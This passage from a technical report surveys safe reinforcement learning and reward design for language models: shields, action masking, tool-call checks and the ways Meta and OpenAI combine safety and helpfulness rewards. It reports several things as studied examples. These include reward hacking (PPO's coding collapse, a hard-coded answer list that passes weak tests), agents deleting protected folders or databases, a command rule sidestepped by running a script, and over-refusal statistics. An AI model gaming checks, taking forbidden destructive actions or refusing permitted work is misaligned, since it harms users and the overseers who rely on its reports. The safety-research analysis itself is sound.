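Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted a controller that never breaks a limit, even while it is still learning. One of their examples is the cooling system of a data centre, where the temperature has to stay below a threshold. Their safety layer comes after the policy and predicts what a proposed action $a$ will do to a measured quantity:

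$$c_{\text{next}} \approx c + g\cdot a.$$

Here $c$ is the current reading, and $g$ is a small neural network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects it. If the prediction is above the limit $C$, the layer substitutes the closest action that meets the limit. This is the half-space formula again, applied to an action instead of a gradient:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \frac{\max(0,\ c + g\cdot a - C)}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

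Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and the policy proposes $(2, 1)$ for two controls that each add one degree per unit. The predicted temperature is 27, which is 2 degrees too high. The squared length of $g$ is 2, so the layer subtracts 1 from each control. The new action is $(1, 0)$, with a predicted temperature of 25.

Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without leaving a safe region. Agents with the layer never left the region in any of the ten runs on each task. Agents that instead lost reward for going near the boundary kept crossing it, no matter which of six distances the penalty started at. On the two spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

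These tasks suit the method because position changes smoothly with force and a controller can correct a bad course within a few steps. The experiments also included a margin before each boundary so that the layer could start correcting early. No violations occurred in the experiments, but the method does not guarantee this, since the network's predictions could be wrong.

### Building a shield from a rule and a model

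*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does offer a guarantee, but the developer has to supply more knowledge. The developer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and provides a rough model of how the environment can behave. A program then treats control as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the controller can keep the rule whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

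One example is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the level to 100 before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and a video game. The shielded agents followed the rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. A shield guarantees safety only if its model of the environment allows for everything the real environment can do.

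Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use shields that allow for chance. The risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose a step leads to a completely safe square 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it leads to a square from which even the most careful agent falls into lava 5 per cent of the time. The risk is 0.005, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows the step and one with a threshold of 0.001 blocks it.

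One experiment tested both thresholds in a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. Unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid world, the shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. Shielded agents soon learned to reach the goal, while unshielded ones were caught more and more often.

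The threshold limits the risk of each action, not of a whole run. If each of 50 steps has a 1 per cent chance of a fall and otherwise returns to a safe state, a threshold of 0.01 allows every step, but the chance of at least one fall is about 40 per cent. The software also has to list every state of the model, which restricts it to small environments.

### What text lacks

Dalal's safety layer depends on a useful measure of distance between actions. A slightly weaker thrust has nearly the same effect as the original, but a similar token may have a different effect. Language models represent tokens as vectors, and number words tend to have similar vectors because they appear in similar places. If a layer changed "take 20 tablets" to "take 12 tablets", the advice might still be dangerous and would be no more correct.

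Harm also depends on the whole response. "Heat the mixture gently" is harmless in a recipe for custard but not in instructions for making an explosive. A shield built like Alshiekh's would block a token only if that token left no safe way to continue. Almost every unfinished answer has a safe continuation, because the model can stop or change the subject. The shield would therefore allow everything up to the token that completed the dangerous instructions, and somebody would have to define which token that was. The water tank's shield has to step in early because the valve can't close immediately, whereas a language model can stop at any token.

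A developer can avoid this problem by holding back the whole response until a classifier has checked it. The response then counts as one action, and the developer can replace it with a fixed refusal if the classifier rejects it. The filter will still make mistakes when the classifier misjudges a response.

A formal guarantee would also require a model of the conversation. The water tank game has 602 states, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens, and the user can reply with anything. A simpler model could leave out most of the wording, but it would still require a way to detect from the text whether a rule had been broken.

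In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a program to learn this kind of translation for tasks such as Sudoku puzzles shown as images. The program learns to recognise which numbers are where from labels that record only whether a move broke a rule. It then rules out moves that the puzzle doesn't allow. They report faster learning and far fewer violations across four tasks. But the developer still has to write down the rules and the conditions for each action, and there is no comparable set of rules for harm in conversation.

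### Masking tokens

When a program can list the allowed actions, it can mask the others. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how this works in a policy that scores every action and converts the scores into probabilities. The program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, which reduces the action's probability to practically zero. If four actions each have a probability of 25 per cent and one is forbidden, the probabilities of the other three rise to 33 per cent. Huang and Ontañón prove that training with these new probabilities gives a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

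A grammar can provide the mask for a language model. After each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid string and masks the rest. If the grammar requires a tool call to name one of three approved databases, the model can't name a fourth. This guarantees the form of the call and any limits written into the grammar, but a valid call can still delete the wrong records.

Masking one token at a time can also distort the model's choices. Suppose a model starts its response with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 10 per cent of the time. Its response follows the grammar 1 per cent of the time after A and 90 per cent of the time after B. Without a mask, about 9 per cent of the valid responses start with A. With the mask, 90 per cent do, because the mask allows both openings and then forces a valid ending. Token masking therefore doesn't produce the valid distribution closest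 to the model's original distribution in KL divergence, in which about 9 per cent of responses start with A.

The update has to use the same probabilities as the sampling. Suppose the grammar allows only one token, and the unmasked model gives it a probability of 1 per cent. With the mask, its probability is 1 and its gradient is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If the training program uses the unmasked probability, a negative advantage makes the only allowed token less likely. Huang and Ontañón tested this mismatch in a strategy game. On the largest map, the agent needed 49 per cent of the training run to solve the task when the update ignored the mask, compared with 18 per cent when the update used it.

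### Masks compared with penalties

A penalty lets the policy choose a forbidden action and then lowers its reward. Huang and Ontañón compared the two approaches in the same game, where an agent had to select a unit on a map and order it to collect resources. They tried four penalty sizes, including zero, and also tested the masked agents with the mask switched off:

| Map size | Chance of selecting a usable unit at random | Reward with the best penalty | Reward with a mask | Reward after removing the mask |
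|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.00 | 40.00 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 40.00 | 25.93 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.00 | 40.00 | 17.32 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.50 | 40.00 | 17.37 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map, and even there the result depended on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1 for each invalid action, the agent stopped selecting invalid units but never collected anything, similar to a language model that becomes safe by refusing every request.

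Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation. An agent in a dungeon can go downstairs only when it is standing on a staircase. Each time it tries to do so elsewhere, training makes the action less likely. The same parameters control its behaviour everywhere, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases that the agent hasn't reached yet. For a simplified policy, they prove that the probability of the action at its first valid opportunity is at most

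$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ grows with each update that discourages this one. With 20 actions, the probability starts at 5 per cent. Once $K$ reaches 5, it is no more than about 0.03 per cent.

Language models also share parameters across contexts, so penalising an agent for deleting files when it shouldn't might make it reluctant to delete them when a user asks. But Zabounidis and colleagues tested only game-playing agents, and a pretrained language model may be better at telling the two situations apart.

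Masks avoid this suppression, but an agent can come to depend on them, as the last column of the table shows. On the largest map, the agent without its mask chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps, because it had never needed to learn which units were valid. Zabounidis and colleagues address this by training the network to predict which actions are valid while the true mask is still in use, so that the predictions can replace the mask after training. In their main comparison, an agent scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 43.9 with true ones.

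### Listing the allowed actions in the prompt

Verbalized Action Masking (*VAM*; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the mask in words and doesn't block any tokens. It gives a language model a chess position, all the legal moves and a list of allowed moves, which may be shorter than the list of legal ones. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. If the move isn't on the allowed list, or the program can't read it, the response gets a fixed negative score and the attempt ends.

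The program limits which moves are allowed so that the model tries different ones. In GRPO, if all eight responses in a group choose the same move, they get the same score and their advantages are zero. The program therefore checks whether any response contains the move that Stockfish, a chess engine, rates highest. If none does, it removes the moves already tried from the allowed list and samples eight more responses. It samples at most four rounds, or 32 responses, per position.

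Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. With a matched number of samples, both models solved more puzzles when trained with the new method than with ordinary GRPO, and the smaller model trained with the new method solved more than the larger one trained with GRPO. Both also made better moves on average in full games against a weak version of Stockfish. The shrinking list may not explain the whole gain, because the published prompt for the new method also describes the allowed moves as often promising, while the GRPO prompt has no such list.

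Zhang and colleagues point out that an infinitely large penalty would turn the list into a hard mask. Raising the penalty in GRPO won't do this, because standardising the scores limits the penalty's effect, as it does for the multiplier in SAFETY-GRPO. If all eight responses break the rule, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the list from them. The paper does not report how often the trained models still chose a move outside the list.

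Chess also has a complete list of moves and an exact test of whether each is legal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many other problems have neither.

### Rejecting a tool call

A tool call is the part of a language model's output that most resembles a machine's action, because it has an effect outside the text and a program can inspect it before it runs. For example, a checker could refuse any command that deletes files outside a project folder and return an error message. Bista's safety layer for computer networks follows the same pattern. But a rule about commands can miss other ways of doing the same thing, such as writing and running a script that deletes the files.

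Training also requires a rule for scoring a refused call. Suppose an agent attempts a coding task four times. In two attempts, it tries to delete a protected folder, gets an error message, carries on and passes the tests. In the other two, it never tries to delete the folder, and it passes the tests once. If only the tests count, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives both attempts with a refused call an advantage of about 0.58, which makes the forbidden call more likely.

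Subtracting 0.5 for a refused call changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. The two attempts with a refused call now have an advantage of zero, so the success that followed the forbidden call no longer reinforces it. The clean success has an advantage of 1.41 and the clean failure −1.41.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss the same choice for shields that replace an action. The training program can punish the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. They warn that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions in either case, so the shield has to stay on. Punishment may also slow the search for good behaviour. In one of their grid worlds, the only robot that found the best route received no punishment.

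If a shield replaces a tool call, an ordinary update would treat the replacement as the call the policy sampled, even if the policy gave it a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections after the policy has chosen can bias learning. Refusing the call and returning an error message avoids this mismatch, because the record keeps the refused call as the model's action and the error as the environment's response.

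The policy then learns to act in an environment where dangerous calls do nothing. Training discourages these calls only if refusals reduce the reward or waste useful time. An agent trained with a safety layer can still learn to avoid danger itself. In videos of one of the spaceship tasks, Dalal and colleagues show the layer making fewer corrections as the agent learns to steer away from the walls. They don't report how the trained agent behaves with the layer switched off.

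### Blocking an action or withholding its reward

A gate can make a forbidden action less likely, but it can't undo one. If a coding agent deletes a database and a gate then cancels the reward for passing its tests, the agent may learn not to do it again, but the database is gone. A shield would have prevented the deletion. By this definition, Verbalized Action Masking is a gate with an added penalty, since it gives a chess move its score only if the move is on the allowed list.

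Harmful text that a chatbot produces in training usually reaches nobody, so a gate may be enough then, and a shield matters mainly after release. An agent with access to real systems can do damage on its first training step, so it needs a shield from the start.

A developer can combine a checker that blocks forbidden actions with a gate or penalty in training that makes the agent propose fewer of them. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden action in 20 per cent of tasks and the checker blocks 90 per cent of those proposals, so the agent carries one out in 2 per cent of tasks. If the gate or penalty reduces the proposals to 2 per cent of tasks, the agent carries one out in only 0.2 per cent, assuming the checker is as accurate on the remaining proposals. That assumption may not hold if the gate relies on the same checker, because training will then discourage the actions the checker catches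 and leave the ones it misses.

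## How do developers combine rule checks with learned reward scores?

A gate is one of several ways to combine a check and a learned score into the single reward that a policy update needs. Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of four of these methods. All four are simpler than learned multipliers or projection because the developer chooses a formula before reinforcement learning starts and doesn't change it.

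Responses A and B from the start of the report show how the four differ. A scores 1.0 for helpfulness ($h$) and 0.2 for safety ($s$), while B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A safety score under 0.5 is a failure.

| Form | Reward | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | $s$ if $s < 0.5$, otherwise $h$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | $h + s$ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Product | $h \cdot s$ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gate | $h$ if $s \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

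Only the sum prefers the unsafe response. The other three can also go wrong, in ways that this pair of responses doesn't reveal.

### Switching between two scores

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes a switch. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, on the grounds that the two goals can conflict and confuse a single model. It also tagged the training prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was

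$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt has a tag or } s < 0.15, \\ h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses (recall). At that recall, if the policy gives 1,000 unsafe responses to prompts without a tag, the formula rewards 450 of them for helpfulness alone.

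The tags are meant to compensate for this, but helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on tagged prompts, so a one-line refusal with a safety score of 0.95 gets a higher reward than a careful, useful answer with a safety score of 0.90.

The formula also compares the scores of two different models as if they were on the same scale. Suppose one response gets a reward of 0.14 from its safety score, and another, which is perfectly safe but clumsy, gets 0.05 from its helpfulness score. Training then favors the unsafe response. Meta then converted the rewards with the logit function, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, and rescaled them to balance the KL penalty, but neither step changes which response ranks higher.

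The size of the second reward model's contribution is unclear. On the safety test set, the safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5 per cent of response pairs and the helpfulness model on 62.8 per cent. The gap was wider on the pairs annotators found easiest, at 94.3 against 89.9 per cent. *Llama 2* doesn't compare the switch with another way of combining the scores. Meta also used the switch with PPO only after several rounds of fine-tuning on the model's best-scoring responses, so the quality of the finished models is weak evidence of how well the formula works.

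### Adding up graded rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a sum that OpenAI researchers built from many small checks. Each check is a proposition about the response, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses the request or criticises the user. A language model grades each proposition by answering yes or no, and the program uses its probability of answering yes. The total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

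$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a graded feature and $w_i$ its weight. The rules depend on the request. A refusal counts in a response's favour if the user wants advice on committing a crime, and against it if the user wants to know how to stop a computer process.

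The program fits the weights before reinforcement learning, using sets of four artificial responses that the rules can rank. For each pair, it minimises

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + R(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R(x, y_{\text{better}})\right).$$

Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to instructions for a crime and 1 point to a polite refusal. With all the rule weights at zero, the loss is $1 + 3 - 1 = 3$. It falls to zero when the rules add 3 more points to the refusal than to the instructions, which puts the refusal ahead by the required margin of 1. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

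These weights are only as reliable as the examples used to set them. If the policy later learns to write criminal instructions that earn 7 points from the reward model, a 3-point advantage for the refusal is no longer enough to make it score higher.

Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training that added safety comparisons labelled by people. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. For the last column, the classifier Llama Guard 2 judged responses to a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts written by real users.

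| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids needless refusals | F1 | Safe on real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 | 85.67% |
| With human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 | 98.76% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 | 95.19% |

The paper's main result is an F1 score of 97.1 for rule-based rewards, compared with 91.7 for human feedback. All of the difference comes from fewer needless refusals, and the model trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe than the one trained with human feedback. A model with no safety training scored 95.8, nearly as high as the rule-based model, probably because only 70 of the prompts in that test called for a refusal. The results on real unsafe prompts show the benefit of rule-based rewards more clearly.

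A direct rule can be easier to control than a learned score, because a rule against needless refusals takes effect as soon as the policy produces one. In contrast, the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the examples with harmless requests included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model didn't learn to penalize refusing them. The researchers had to add refusals to the data and train again.

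The rules still depend on the model that grades them. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 94 per cent of the time and the smallest only 44 per cent. Policies trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more harmless requests.

Fitting the weights seems to matter less for safety than for style. In a test on a smaller policy, the fitted weights gave an F1 score of 94.1, while two hand-picked sets gave 93.1 and 92.9, differences of about one standard error. But the share of refusals with the required style was 77 per cent with the fitted weights, 3 per cent with the first hand-picked set, and 68 per cent with the second, which was the first multiplied by ten.

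### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Rule-based rewards first sort requests into those to refuse and those to answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this is brittle. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a compound used in fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's newer method, which the company used for GPT-5, scores the response instead:

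$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Both get a combined reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1.0, for a combined reward of 0.6. Training therefore encourages the policy to give useful answers within the rules. If the safety score is 0, the combined reward is 0 however helpful the answer is.

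When both scores are above 0, however, multiplying them still trades safety off against helpfulness. A response that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety earns 0.8, while a fully compliant one that scores 0.7 for helpfulness earns 0.7. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but this formula would give the borderline violation the higher reward.

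Multiplying scores also requires them to have a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score would change the two rewards to 1.6 and 1.7 and reverse their order, whereas doubling every helpfulness score would not change the order. With a sum, adding a constant to every helpfulness score doesn't affect the order, but doubling those scores gives helpfulness twice the weight. The raw output of an ordinary reward model has no fixed zero, so a developer can't simply multiply it by a safety score.

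In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and one with the new method. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the responses. The new version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. On openly malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal that offers safety information scores 2, so part of the gain may come from longer refusals.

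Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's content policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Safe responses | More helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: new method against refusal training | 90% and 87% | 53% and 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 90% and 85% | 56% and 32% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe responses were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons and similar risks, a grader model judged 14.7 per cent of them to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. A safety score that penalises severe violations more than slight ones should produce this result, but the two models differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

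Even the controlled experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards, because the new method also changed the earlier supervised training. That training taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues don't report a version that uses the same examples but combines the rewards with a sum or a gate.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives a reason for caution about partial answers. It tests models on sets of prompts that describe the same task with benign, ambiguous or malicious intent. Some models looked safe on average but changed their behaviour when the prompt's wording changed slightly, or gave unsafe information in an abstract answer. A safety score that treats general wording as a sign of harmlessness would reward those unsafe abstract answers.

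### Gating a reward with several judges

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) presents Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method developed at Meta that withholds the reward from a response if any of a set of pass/fail judges rejects it. The method uses this gate because reward models often score plainly wrong answers higher than correct ones. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model gave 4.75 points to a solution that simplified an expression to 15, and 4.59 to one that reached the correct answer, −15.

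For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every check,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's raw score and $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt, either a good answer from the training data or one that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. If a response passes, its reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer it to the baseline. A response that scores 0.5 points above the baseline receives a reward of about 0.62 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

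Xu and colleagues calibrate the score this way because raw scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Calibration also keeps the gate from ranking failed responses above good ones. A failed response gets a reward of 0, but raw scores can be negative. One good response in their examples scored −0.44, so without calibration it would have ranked below a failed response.

One of the three training algorithms also multiplies the reward by

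$$\max\left(1 - \frac{k}{K},\ 0\right),$$

where $k$ is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability for the response, and $K$ is a limit. If the response has used up a quarter of the limit, its reward falls from 0.62 to 0.47.

Some of the judges are programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run unit tests on code, or check more than 30 kinds of instruction, such as a request for two paragraphs. Others are language models that check for needless refusals, false statements or unsafe content. Each model's verdict is pass or fail, depending on which of the two words it gives the higher probability, and the model doesn't write the verdict out.

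Running the code matters even when the problem is simple. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model gives 1.8 points to a program with a hard-coded list of supposed cubes and 0.96 to one that Xu and colleagues label as high quality. But the second program takes a square root where it needs a cube root, so it rejects 27. The list is correct up to 1,728, so the first program, though bad, would pass a set of tests with only small positive numbers, while the second would fail.

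CGPO comes with three training algorithms:

| Algorithm | What the policy learns from | What happens if no response passes |
|---|---|---|
| CRPG, a policy gradient method | All responses, with the batch's average reward subtracted | Makes all of them less likely |
| CODPO, based on DPO | The highest-scoring response that passes and the lowest-scoring one that fails | Skips the prompt |
| CRRAFT, based on imitation | The highest-scoring response that passes and stays close to the reference policy | Uses the baseline response if it passes, otherwise skips the prompt |

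None of them uses a multiplier, which Xu and colleagues present as an advantage because there is less to tune. They prove that CRPG approaches the best policy that passes every check, provided such a policy exists and some further assumptions hold. A real model often can't predict which of its responses will pass. Suppose detailed answers pass 90 per cent of the time and then earn 0.9, while cautious ones always pass and earn 0.7. The detailed style has the higher average reward, 0.81, although one in ten of its responses fails.

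The method also gives each kind of task its own judges and settings, though general chat, instruction following, and mathematics and code share one reward model for helpfulness. Two other reward models cover safety and engagement (a prediction of whether users will like a response). On tasks with exact judges, such as mathematics, the policy may move further from the reference policy and samples more responses per prompt than in general chat, where the judges are less precise.

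Xu and colleagues argue that separating the tasks avoids compromises between conflicting goals, but the tasks' gradients can still oppose one another because the program adds them up with fixed weights and applies the total to one set of parameters. Someone also has to choose those weights, and Xu and colleagues leave automatic weighting to future work.

### What the gate achieved on Llama 3

The experiment used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, engagement, and resistance to harmful requests. After supervised training and a short round of DPO, each method ran for 600 training steps. PPO used a single reward model trained on all the preference data and no judges.

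AlpacaEval-2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming problems, which the model attempts either directly or after seeing four solved examples.

| Test | Before | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
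| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% | 51% |
| Unsafe responses | 3% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Needless refusals | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 24% |

The paper's abstract reports gains over PPO of 7.4 per cent on AlpacaEval-2, 12.5 per cent on Arena-Hard and 5 per cent on HumanEval, but no single model achieved all three. The Arena-Hard figure comes from CRRAFT and the HumanEval figure from CRPG with four examples. The AlpacaEval-2 figure matches neither model's results, which show gains of 1.1 points for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT.

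Xu and colleagues describe PPO's collapse on the coding tests as severe reward hacking, which means that the policy raised its score without doing the task. Yet the same model solved 66 per cent of the HumanEval problems after seeing four examples, so it could still program. It had probably stopped presenting its code in a form that the test could read. The starting model had a milder version of the same problem, solving 15 per cent without examples and 70 per cent with them.

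PPO differed from CGPO in many ways, so a second experiment is more informative about the gate. Xu and colleagues trained CRPG again without judges and changed nothing else. After about 180 steps, its direct coding scores dropped much as PPO's had. It also improved less in mathematics than the version with judges.

The results for safety are less favourable. CRPG had the fewest needless refusals but raised the share of unsafe responses from 3 to 5 per cent. CODPO lowered that share but had more needless refusals than CRPG. All three algorithms used the same judges and reward models, so the gate alone doesn't determine the balance between caution and helpfulness.

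### How judge errors add up

When a gate requires a response to pass every check, the checks' wrong rejections also add up. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 3 per cent of good responses, the share that passes all ten is $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, so the gate rejects about 26 per cent of good responses. To keep that total at 5 per cent, each check could wrongly reject only about 0.5 per cent.

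The checks may not be independent. If all ten wrongly reject the same unusual responses, the total could be as low as 3 per cent, the error rate of a single check. Using different judges for different tasks, as CGPO does, also lowers the total because each response faces fewer checks. Two checks with the same error rate would wrongly reject only about 6 per cent.

Extra checks don't necessarily catch more bad responses. If an answer's only fault is a false date, only the judge for factual accuracy is relevant. Adding nine judges for length, format and tone creates more chances to reject good answers by mistake, but doesn't make the system more likely to catch the false date.

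When check results are added together, a wrong verdict lowers a response's score by only that check's weight, so one mistake does less damage. Errors can still compound in rule-based rewards, because some features multiply the scores of several graded propositions to estimate whether a response is ideal. At the best grader's average accuracy of about 94 per cent, four independent judgements would all be correct only 77 per cent of the time.

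Some wrong rejections follow a pattern that the policy can learn. CGPO's mathematics judge rejects a correct answer if the model doesn't state it in the required format. Xu and colleagues accept this because it trains the model to follow instructions. If a judge consistently misclassified medical explanations as dangerous advice, the policy would also learn to avoid them.

### When no response passes

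Difficult checks cause another problem in GRPO. If 2 per cent of responses pass a gate, the probability that a group of 16 contains none is

$$0.98^{16} \approx 0.72.$$

In 72 per cent of groups, every reward is then zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Cutting that share to 10 per cent would require sampling 114 responses per prompt. Raising the pass rate takes much less compute, since at a pass rate of 10 per cent, only 19 per cent of groups of 16 have all-zero rewards.

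A group with one passing response gives only a crude signal. Because GRPO standardises the rewards, that response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$ whether its reward was 0.1 or 0.9. The learned score affects the update only when at least two responses pass. Other conditional rewards can also stop the learned score from affecting the update, including those in GDPO, a variant of GRPO discussed further under normalisation.

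CGPO's algorithms handle empty groups differently. CODPO skips them, so the hardest prompts contribute nothing. CRRAFT can fall back on the baseline response, which gives the policy at least one example that passes. CRPG compares rewards across the whole batch, so if responses to other prompts pass, it lowers the probability of every response in the empty group. But because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, these updates cancel out over many samples if every response to a prompt earns the same reward, leaving only noise.

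A developer can avoid empty groups by giving partial credit, for example by rewarding a program for the fraction of unit tests it passes. The product in safe-completion training gives partial credit for safety, so two flawed responses can still have different scores. But a response that breaks a rule can still receive some reward, which the gate was meant to prevent.

### What developers leave out

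The published formulas cover only part of the training. Yuan and colleagues explain how OpenAI rewards responses to safety-related prompts, but their main text gives no accuracy for either of the two reward models, so outsiders can't estimate how often the safety score is wrong. The main text also doesn't explain how OpenAI balances these prompts against training on mathematics, code and other tasks. Mu and colleagues released code and data for rule-based rewards, but the content policy in their experiments is a simplified example, not one that OpenAI applies to its products.

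Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By their account, Anthropic preferred responses that both followed its policy and were more helpful, without explicitly optimising a combined score. The papers on the four forms date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't show how developers combine rewards for models released in 2026.

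## Why do the thresholds of different reward models depend on each other?

Switches, gates and multipliers all rely on thresholds, and the simplest way to choose thresholds is one score at a time. This works only if the best threshold for one score stays the same when training also optimizes another. A reward model only approximates what people want, so raising its score improves the responses up to a point and then makes them worse, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022 for individual reward models. In October 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues published what they believe was the first study of overoptimization with combined reward models.

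### Finding the proxy points

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. They scored each reply in two ways by comparing it with the one in the dataset. METEOR measures how closely the words, synonyms and phrasing match. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

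Human ratings would have been expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality with the average of six other metrics. Three measure word overlap with the dataset's reply, and three the variety and length of the model's text. They chose this average because it fell when training pushed METEOR or intent too far, and they state that it doesn't model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when overoptimization occurs, but not how common it is.

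A score's proxy point is the value beyond which raising it lowers quality. To find the two proxy points separately, Moskovitz and colleagues trained five models on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. To find the proxy points jointly, they pooled the data from these runs, fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores, and took its highest point, which differed from the pair of separate peaks. The constrained runs then used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

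### Training up to a proxy point

A safety floor only has to be reached, whereas a proxy point is a value that the score should reach and not pass. Moskovitz and colleagues tried four ways of writing this down:

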